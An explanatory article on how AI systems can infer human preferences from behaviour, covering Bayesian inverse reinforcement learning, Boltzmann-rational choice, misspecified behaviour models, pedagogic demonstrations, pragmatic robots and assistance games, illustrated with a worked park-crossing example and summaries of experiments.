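# Robust and informative ways for AI systems to interpret human feedback

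## How behaviour becomes evidence about what a person wants

Reward learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can use people's behaviour to infer what they want, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence may be a demonstration of a task, a choice between two options, a correction or an instruction. Researchers took up this approach because objectives are hard to write down correctly. But to infer anything from a person's behaviour, the machine must assume something about how her wants produce that behaviour, and the assumption may be wrong.

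*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small navigation task, which can be pictured as crossing a park. A person can take the pavement, which is always acceptable, or cut across the grass, which may or may not be. A robot watches her to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If she takes the pavement, that is some evidence that the grass is off limits, but not proof, since she might have taken the pavement anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on what she would have done if the grass had been allowed, which the robot never sees.

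### From a route to a probability

A state is the situation at a given moment, here the walker's position. An action is what she does next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number representing how much the person wants it. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function behind observed behaviour. The system that does this is called the learner, or in many papers the robot.

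Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour, and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. They described an agent that keeps returning to a state from which chance may send it to any of three places. The agent's policy would make sense if the reward were at any one of the three, so the evidence doesn't justify choosing one.

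The probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

On the right, P(R) is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to reward function R before it sees anything. P(behaviour | R) is the behaviour model, the learner's assumption about how likely each action is for a person with that reward function. The learner multiplies the two, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of R after the observation. The sign ∝ shows that the formula leaves out the rescaling.

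The park example has two candidate reward functions, one on which the grass is fine to walk on and one on which it is off limits. Suppose the learner gives each a probability of 1/2, and the walker is a literal human, who acts only to reach her goal and gives no thought to what an observer will infer. If the grass is fine, both routes suit her equally and she takes each half the time. If it is off limits, she always takes the pavement. When the learner sees her on the pavement, it multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that she would take the pavement under it. This gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "off limits" and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "fine". The first product is twice the second, so the posterior is 2/3 for "off limits" and 1/3 for "fine". If she had crossed the grass, the learner would have been certain that it was fine.

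This literal interpretation of her walk is cautious. A second crossing on the pavement raises the probability that the grass is off limits from 2/3 to 4/5, and a third raises it to 8/9. Multiplying the evidence in this way assumes that she follows the same policy each time. Ramachandran and Amir make this assumption explicitly. The result also depends on the prior. A learner that began with a 90 per cent probability that the grass was fine to walk on would still assign only 18 per cent to "off limits" after one crossing.

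With two candidate reward functions, the sum fits on one line. Realistic problems have far too many candidates to write it out this way, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, outside a few special cases, the posterior has no exact solution and has to be approximated.

### The Boltzmann model

A walker who never once sets foot on forbidden grass is not a realistic person. People get distracted and misjudge things. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that they choose better actions more often, though not always:

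P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the best action approaches one. Someone who chooses by this formula is called Boltzmann-rational, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form. Some papers replace β with a temperature, equal to 1/β.

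In the park example, reaching the far side could be worth 10 points, with 1 point deducted for walking on forbidden grass. If the grass is off limits, Q is 10 for the pavement and 9 for the grass, so the walker takes the pavement 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at β = 5. If the grass is fine, Q is 10 for both routes and she takes each half the time at any β, which is where the one half in the literal calculation came from.

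The learner's conclusions also differ between the same two values of β. If it sees her on the pavement, it gives "off limits" a probability of 59 per cent with β = 1 and 66.5 per cent with β = 5, close to the 2/3 for the faultless walker. The gap is much wider if it sees her on the grass. It then gives "fine" a probability of 65 per cent with β = 1, because it allows that she may have made a mistake, and 98.7 per cent with β = 5. So β also sets how much weight the learner gives to a single choice, even a mistaken one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that, in general, the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed β rises. They also prove that if the person chose badly, the probability of her choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They observe that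 earlier work often left β at 1 by default or set it by rule of thumb.

Doubling every reward and halving β does not change the person's behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares a little but chooses carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, provided that the rescaled reward is among the candidates. In the park example, the learner considers only a penalty of 1 point or no penalty. The rescaled reward is not an option, so the error in β distorts the probabilities the learner assigns to these two candidates.

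Ramachandran and Amir adopted the exponential formula partly because it is easy to reason with. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a better reason in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we assume only that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the exponential is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. This is an argument for using the formula as a default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way, and in one respect they clearly don't.

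The formula comes from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce devised for choices among distinct options, and it predicts poorly when several options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 77 people online. One group chose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. A second group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, much like the one already there. The Boltzmann model counts each route separately and predicted that only 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. The groups were small, but the park example shows how the same error affects inference. A learner that counts three parallel lines across the lawn as three options assigns a probability of 1/4 to the walker taking the pavement when the grass is fine. One sighting there then gives a probability of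 4/5 for "off limits", compared with 2/3 in the literal calculation, even though the walker's behaviour is the same.

### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

Walking a route is a demonstration, but Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula also covers much of the behaviour around machines that looks nothing like one. Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats a piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options. Interpreting that choice requires knowing what else the person could have done and translating each option into a trajectory, a complete course of action for the machine, because the reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times the reward of its corresponding trajectory.

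In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, and each option stands for itself. In a demonstration, she implicitly chooses from all the trajectories she could have performed. A correction, such as a push on a moving robot arm, is a choice among all the pushes she could have given, and each push stands for the arm's planned path bent smoothly to pass through the position the push would move it to. When she switches the machine off, her other option was to leave it alone. Switching it off stands for the path up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the path the machine was about to complete.

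Suppose the robot has set off across the lawn. Finishing the trip is worth 1 point if the grass is fine and −1 if it is off limits, and standing still is worth 0. With β = 1 and an even prior, a press of the off switch raises the probability that the grass is off limits from 50 to 73 per cent. The person meant only to stop the robot, but the learner can also use this evidence tomorrow in another park.

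The framework is widely used. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to express six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and switching off. The two-option case is the standard model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard RLHF methods treat β as a fixed number.

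The formula is weakest when nobody has listed the options a person could have chosen. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that for demonstrations this list is very large and possibly infinite, which makes the formula hard to apply directly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may also have the wrong list.

### One walk, several conclusions

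Here are four walkers the robot might be watching, and what it should conclude in each case after seeing one crossing on the pavement, if it starts from an even prior.

| The walker | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Chance of pavement if grass is off limits | Probability of "off limits" after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, indifferent between the routes | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Literal, takes the short cut nine times in ten when she may | 1/10 | 1 | 10/11 |
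| Keeps to the pavement out of habit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Has misread the sign and believes the opposite of the truth | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The footsteps are the same in all four rows, but they range from strong evidence against the grass to moderate evidence in its favour. If a walker knew that the robot was learning from her, and would have crossed the lawn to show that it was fine, her taking the pavement would settle the matter. The learner cannot tell from a single crossing which row it is in, so it has to assume one. A mismatch between that assumption and how the person actually acts is called misspecification.

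The mismatch can be in any part of the behaviour model. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A learner that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In other cases the person doesn't yet know what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann formula describes someone who acts imperfectly on her reward function, not someone who is still finding out what it is.

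Informativeness is how far an observation narrows the learner's beliefs about the reward function under its behaviour model. The even prior in the park example has one bit of uncertainty, which a single yes-or-no answer would remove. Watching the indifferent literal walker cross once removes 0.31 bits on average, and watching the creature of habit removes none. A less rational person can be more informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a far-sighted driver who merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, and a short-sighted one who starts to overtake only if she likes it. A learner that knows the second driver is short-sighted can tell whether she likes speed, but it cannot tell this about the first. Because informativeness depends on the behaviour model, a learner with the wrong model can narrow its beliefs just as sharply around the wrong answer.

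Robustness is how little the inferred reward, or the resulting performance, suffers when the behaviour model is wrong. Suppose the robot has an urgent delivery, for which the short cut across the lawn gains 0.6 points, and trespassing still loses 1. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner does best, on average, by acting on the mean of its posterior over rewards. If the walker is the creature of habit, her route carries no information, so the probability that the grass is off limits should stay at 1/2, and taking the short cut gains 0.1 points on average. A robot that mistakes her for an indifferent literal walker raises that probability to 2/3 and keeps to the pavement, so it forgoes 0.6 points on every delivery if the grass is in fact fine to cross. Freedman and colleagues note that a learner can easily detect its mistake when a person does something its model rules out, but this walker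 never does. After she has made ten crossings on the pavement, the robot puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 1,024 in 1,025.

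## How people act when they know they are teaching

The four walkers in the park aren't thinking about the robot watching them. People who know that someone is learning from them often act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone in her kitchen works efficiently and keeps the raw meat away from other food. If a beginner is watching, she may make a point of washing her hands where he can see, because he needs to learn that raw chicken must not touch anything else. A pedagogic human is someone who chooses her actions at least partly to teach an observer.

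### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues built on a model of teaching by example that the psychologists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths published in 2014. Suppose a teacher wants to teach the concept "even numbers" with three examples. Someone who draws even numbers at random, putting each one back, is as likely to draw {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}. But a learner who sees three 2s will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

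Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. Let these be the only two concepts, equally likely at first, and let the numbers run from 1 to 1,000. There are 500 even numbers, so under "even numbers" any particular sequence of three has a probability of 1 in 125 million. Under "the number 2", three 2s are certain and the other sequence is impossible. After {2, 2, 2}, the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of about 1 in 125 million. After {2, 18, 202}, it is certain. A good teacher picks examples that rule out the alternatives:

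P(teacher picks d | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

Here h is the concept and d is the set of examples. The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 she picks a set at random. At α = 1 she picks each set in proportion to the probability the learner would assign to the right concept after seeing it. As α grows without limit, her probability of picking the best set approaches 1.

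To model demonstrations, Ho and colleagues put a reward function R in place of the concept and a trajectory j in place of the examples. The calculation has three steps:

1. P(doing j | R) is the probability that someone who is only carrying out the task would take trajectory j. It is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual actions.
2. P(observing R | j) is what an observer would infer from j by Bayes' rule, if he assumed that the person was only doing the task. Ho and colleagues give every reward function the same prior probability.
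3. P(showing j | R) is proportional to P(observing R | j)^α.

In the park, an observer who sees the indifferent literal walker on the pavement gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is fine to walk on. If the observer sees her on the grass, that probability is 1. When the grass is fine and she wants to show this, the pavement has a weight of 1/3 and the grass a weight of 1 at α = 1, so she crosses the grass three times in four, compared with half the time when she is only going for a walk. At α = 2, she crosses it nine times in ten. If the grass is off limits, she keeps to the pavement at any α above zero, because crossing would convince the observer that the grass is fine.

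The observer in step 2 interprets her actions literally, though a learner that knew it was being taught could also reason about step 3. The formula also ignores any downside of the demonstration for the teacher. Suppose the lawn is so muddy that, when not teaching, she would cross it on only one walk in a hundred even if crossing were allowed. At α = 5, the model still has her cross it 97 per cent of the time when she is teaching. A later version, in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), gives the teacher one goal about the task and another about what the observer comes to believe, and lets her weigh them against each other.

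### Clearer routes, detours and loops

One route to a goal can be clearer evidence of that goal than another. Ho and colleagues prove this for a grid three squares wide and two high. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row, and goals X and Y are in the top corners. She can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. If she only wants to get there, she has no reason to prefer either route. Someone heading for Y would have to make two mistakes to reach X by the first route, but only one by the second. Going left first is therefore better evidence that X is the goal, so a teacher will favour it.

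Ho and colleagues tested the idea with 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. The grid had three possible goals. In the Do condition, participants saw on screen where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. In the Show condition, they had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best distinguished that goal from the others. The average was 1.82 trials out of three in Show and 1.05 in Do. The partner could have learned the reward's location just by seeing where the participant ended up, yet people in Show still tended to take the clearer route.

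The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people in Show swerved more often on their way to it, on an average of 0.83 trials out of three compared with 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may swerve to signal that they are heading "directly" for the goal. They tested for this pattern only after noticing it in the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The second experiment was about teaching which tile colours were safe, because a goal's location doesn't help on a different map. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one, which gave them points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2 points. After practising with all eight reward functions, 58 people played rounds in which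 they knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show condition expected a partner to watch their moves, then play on a different grid and add to their bonus.

People in the Do group took efficient paths. People in the Show group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. Once they had reached a coloured tile, 87 per cent of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent in the Do group. The two groups won about the same number of points.

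Ho and colleagues then fitted both models to the paths. Boltzmann planning described the Do group better, and the showing model described the Show group better. The planning model's randomness could be increased to improve its fit, so the detours were not just carelessness. The best-fitting α for the Show group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. These values are rough because other parameters varied along with α, but a learner cannot take a single value of α from them.

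Detours in this game only took time, but in a later experiment in *Communication in Action* they also lost the player points. Each step lost 1 point and each red tile lost 10. Green tiles sometimes carried the player over the next tile, three times in four in some rounds and one time in four in others. People who had to show a partner which kind of round it was made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who were only playing, and the odds that a given jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. A risky jump is informative because nobody would try it without expecting it to work. These 80 participants were willing to lose points to teach, though they were teaching how the tiles worked, not what was desirable.

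Showing also helps learners that don't assume they are being taught. Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-tile paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that searches for the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable. The algorithm assumes that the person is only doing the task, yet the rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones with Show paths than with Do paths, whether the paths came from people or from the models. Showing helped human observers too. In *Communication in Action*, their odds of correctly judging a colour safe or dangerous were about 1.5 times as high after a Show demonstration as after a Do demonstration. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed the tile data to compare literal and pragmatic learners.

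### Rewards and punishments as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. Psychologists often assume that rewards and punishments work as incentives, so a dog that gets a biscuit for an action will repeat it to get more biscuits. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared this with the possibility that the biscuit is a message meaning "that was right".

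The two accounts differ when a task takes several steps. Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a four-step path to the house. She gives a biscuit worth 1 point for each correct step and a scolding worth −0.5 for each step back. A dog that walks straight in earns 4 points. A dog that takes one step back and repeats the correct step before going in earns 4.5, and each further repetition adds another half point. A dog that wants as much reward as possible and has plenty of time should keep putting off going in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thinks of her rewards as incentives should avoid creating one. The loop does no harm if the dog treats each biscuit as evidence of which action she wants.

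In the first experiment, participants trained 24 cartoon dogs to reach a house along a path without entering the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Participants also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that brings the dog back to where it started with a net reward. One loop took the dog through the garden and back to the start but still earned 1.20 points on average, where a treat was worth 1. The results were similar when Ho and colleagues replaced the scale with only physical or only verbal responses.

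Ho and colleagues also tested whether people would withdraw the rewards once the dog had learned the task. Participants trained one dog over several simulated days, and the dog was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, the garden loop still earned 0.67 points. After seven, its average value was 0.19 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. By then, people were giving smaller rewards for correct steps along the way, but were still giving them. This longer experiment is weaker evidence against the incentive account, since the loop had nearly stopped earning points. Ho and colleagues reply that a teacher trying to remove the loop could easily have made the dog lose points for it. In a third set of experiments, participants trained programs that did learn from their feedback, and the overall pattern again favoured the communication account.

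Participants in the experiments did not seem to share a single code for these messages. In the first experiment, about two fifths rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another two fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently to convey which places were allowed. A learner that takes every treat to mean "correct move" would misread this second group. *Punishment*, a study of how people interpret sanctions, found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but imposes no loss on the offender to be as effective as one that does impose a loss.

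### Whom people think they are teaching

A teacher chooses her demonstration to suit the learner she imagines. Step 2 of the showing model is her estimate of what the observer will infer, and if that estimate is wrong, her demonstration may not suit the actual learner. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people picture a learning machine. They asked people to imagine being its teacher but gave them no way to intervene. Nine people commented aloud on videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake. Another 34 then answered written questions about two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing medicine across a table.

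The observers could tell that the robots were improving. They explained the robots' behavior in terms of goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning, and often described these as they would a person's. In the first study, for example, one inference was that the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. In the second study, Hilpert and colleagues split the answers into 1,105 statements and found only eight cases in which someone explicitly described machine learning. The questions may have encouraged this, since they asked directly what goals and knowledge the robot had. But it fits the dog experiments, in which people trained the learner as though it would understand what they meant.

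### Differences between teachers

Not everyone who is asked to teach behaves like the teacher in the model. In the three-goal experiment, people in Show took the clearer approach on 61 per cent of the trials that Ho and colleagues scored. *Communication in Action* fitted models to each person's data from the coloured-tile experiment and measured how much the fit improved when the model included a wish to inform an observer. The average improvement was 13.5 in Show and 3.5 in Do, where about 8 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The standard deviation in Show was 8.8, which suggests that ordinary planning described some of the people who had been asked to teach almost as well.

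Conditions were also unusually favourable to teaching. The participants were paid online workers on small grids, and those in the Show condition expected to earn more if their partner learned well. The instructions told participants exactly which goal or colours to convey, whereas a person training a household robot might first have to work out what they want.

A learner also cannot easily tell from one demonstration whether someone is teaching. People who were only doing the three-goal task still took the clearer approach on 35 per cent of the scored trials. If a learner starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the person is teaching, seeing one such approach should raise its estimate to only 63 per cent.

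## Reading behaviour as a message

Many people choose clearer routes and take more risks when they have to show someone else what they know. A learner that accounts for this can draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour.

Listeners do something similar in conversation. If someone says "I ate some of the biscuits", most people conclude that she didn't eat all of them. Her sentence would still be true if she had, but then she could have said "all", which is just as short and tells the listener more. Reasoning from what a speaker said and what she could have said instead is called pragmatic inference, and it relies on her wanting to be understood. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, credit the philosopher Paul Grice with the idea that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and brief.

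The park example has the same structure. "Some" is true whether or not she finished the biscuits, just as the pavement is acceptable whether or not the grass is. "All" is true in only one of the two cases, and the grass is acceptable in only one. A listener who starts from even odds and thinks she picks at random among true sentences would give "not all" a probability of 2/3 after hearing "some". The literal learner gives "off limits" the same probability after seeing the walker on the pavement. To be more confident of "not all" than that, the listener has to assume that she chose her words for his benefit.

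### A learner that expects to be taught

Milli and Dragan build up the pragmatic interpretation in four steps, each of which uses the one before:

1. The literal human takes each route half the time if the grass is fine, and always the pavement if it is off limits.
2. The literal learner expects this, so a crossing on the pavement leaves "fine" with a probability of 1/3.
3. The pedagogic human chooses actions for what they will teach the literal learner. With α = 1 in the showing model, she takes the pavement only one time in four when the grass is fine.
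4. The pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule with the pedagogic human as its behaviour model. The pavement has a probability of 1 if the grass is off limits and 1/4 if it is fine, so the posterior for "off limits" is 4/5.

The more strongly the teacher favours helpful actions, the more the learner can infer from her taking the pavement. The last column of the table shows how many bits of uncertainty one crossing removes on average, if the learner's assumption about her is right.

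| The learner's assumption | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Probability of "off limits" after seeing pavement | Bits removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal and indifferent | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.31 |
| Teaching, α = 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.55 |
| Teaching, α = 2 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 0.76 |
| Teaching, always picks the clearest action | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the teacher would certainly have crossed the grass if it were allowed, so a single crossing on the pavement proves that it isn't. The literal learner would need seven such crossings to be 99 per cent sure. But the proof fails if she was only out for a walk and not trying to teach.

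The reasoning can continue past the fourth step. A teacher who knows that the learner is pragmatic can choose her behaviour accordingly, and the learner can allow for this when interpreting it. With α = 1, the next two rounds raise the probability of "off limits" to 6/7 and then 8/9, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

### Why a shared goal leads to teaching

The showing model assumes that the person wants to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why she would. It describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose actions and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ (theta) that represents what the human wants. Only the human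 knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward.

The robot in this game should learn to help the person get what she wants, rather than to want the same things itself. If she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to get her coffee. The game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but the robot can earn more of the shared reward if it knows θ. The person therefore has a reason to act informatively, and the robot has a reason to learn from what she does.

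Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips.

If she thinks only about her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A literal robot then infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 points on her own output but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

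The same choice is best for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. So an efficient demonstration may not be the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects one. A pragmatic robot would allow for this by taking one of each to mean that θ is in that range, and two paperclips to mean that θ is above it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate.

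This argument relies on an important idealisation. The best pair of policies gives the best result the two players could achieve if they could agree on both policies before the person learns θ, but someone who has just unpacked a household robot has made no such agreement.

### Cooking with a pragmatic robot

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the prior agreement with a model of how people choose. Their person is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of her action now depends on b, the robot's current probabilities for the possible goals:

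P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here Q is the total reward the team can expect if she takes action a, including reward from what the robot does after learning from that action. The formula is circular because Q depends on what the robot learns, which depends on how it thinks she chooses, and how she chooses depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where her way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting her choices are consistent with each other, and compute it backwards from the last step of the task. The person in their model teaches the robot only to the extent that a better-informed robot helps with the task.

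The method was tested in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The team scores only if it finishes the dish the person wants.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot doesn't work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

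Fisac and colleagues then computed how often a team would finish the right dish when there are four possible recipes and the robot starts with no idea which one the person wants.

| Simulated person | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, the second team succeeds more than twice as often as the first. At β = 1, the person's choices are so erratic that neither team does well. These results are for simulated people who behave exactly as the robot assumes. Both the person and the robot differ between the two teams, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of the person's teaching from the benefit of the robot's interpretation.

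### Making the game solvable

Solving an assistance game takes a lot of computation. The method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treats the robot and the person as a single planner. At each step, the planner chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. With four recipes and four actions (three ingredients or waiting), there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. Combined with the robot's four actions, that makes 1,024 options at every step.

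Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. The person knows θ, and the planner has access to the robot's response to each of her actions, so it can compute her best action for each θ directly. That leaves only the robot's four actions to search. This method still finds the optimal solution, and it also works for imperfect people as long as their choices depend on the Q-values.

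With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. An approximate version handled a kitchen with around 10 billion states, which is still far simpler than a real kitchen.

Solving larger games also showed what kinds of messages emerge. In one, the person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). A literal person who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so her first move often leaves the robot unsure. In the solution to the assistance game, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the meal, and it works as a message only because the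 robot knows that she would have picked tomatoes for soup.

In these simulations, success depended heavily on how the person behaved. Averaged over robots trained on different models of her, teams made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when she taught. When she didn't teach, the figure was about 70 per cent if she chose perfectly and about 40 per cent if she was Boltzmann-rational.

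Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of them with a technical background. Each participant cooked four on-screen meals with a pragmatic robot and four with a literal one. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five. Participants knew which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Overall, the pragmatic robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes and none with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

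Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one explained that she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If their behaviour was similar, the advantage came mostly from how the robot interpreted it. But the study had a dozen participants doing two-step tasks, and the experimenters had told them which robot was designed to be taught.

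### The limit on what a literal learner can infer

More rational behaviour doesn't always give a literal learner better evidence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove that there can be a limit to how much such a learner learns from a single action, however well the person chooses it.

Suppose that there are two possible goals. The true one has a prior probability of b and only one optimal action. Its rival has two optimal actions, one of which is the same. A perfect literal human with the true goal always takes the shared action, and one with the rival goal takes it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the true goal after the shared action is

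b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the posterior is 0.4. In the park, "off limits" has one optimal action, "fine" has two and b is 1/2, so the limit is 2/3. This is why raising β from 1 to 5 brought the learner's estimate closer to 2/3 but could not take it above 2/3. In general, if the true goal has k optimal actions and the rival has those k plus others, m in total, the limit is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

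On a second crossing of the park, the learner would exceed the ceiling for the first. Some tasks don't allow a second chance, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more, the person first. She wants either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

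Suppose she wants the squat shape, and the robot gives it a prior probability of 25 per cent. If she puts her block at the side, a literal robot raises this to at most 40 per cent, so it still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, it builds the tall shape, and it does so whenever the prior for the squat shape is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing the person can do will correct it.

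### How the pragmatic robot gets past it

The pragmatic robot imagines a person who is dealing with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 1 for the imagined robot, it would follow a block at the side with another at the side 40 per cent of the time, and follow a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. The person's expected scores are then:

| Her goal | She builds at the side | She builds on top |
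|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape was indifferent between the two moves when she thought only about the blocks. Now that she also considers the robot, she prefers to build on top, because the robot is then less likely to spoil the result. A block at the side therefore suggests that the person wants the squat shape. If she always makes her best move, the pragmatic robot becomes certain that she wants the squat shape and finishes it, whatever its prior, as long as it hadn't ruled out either shape.

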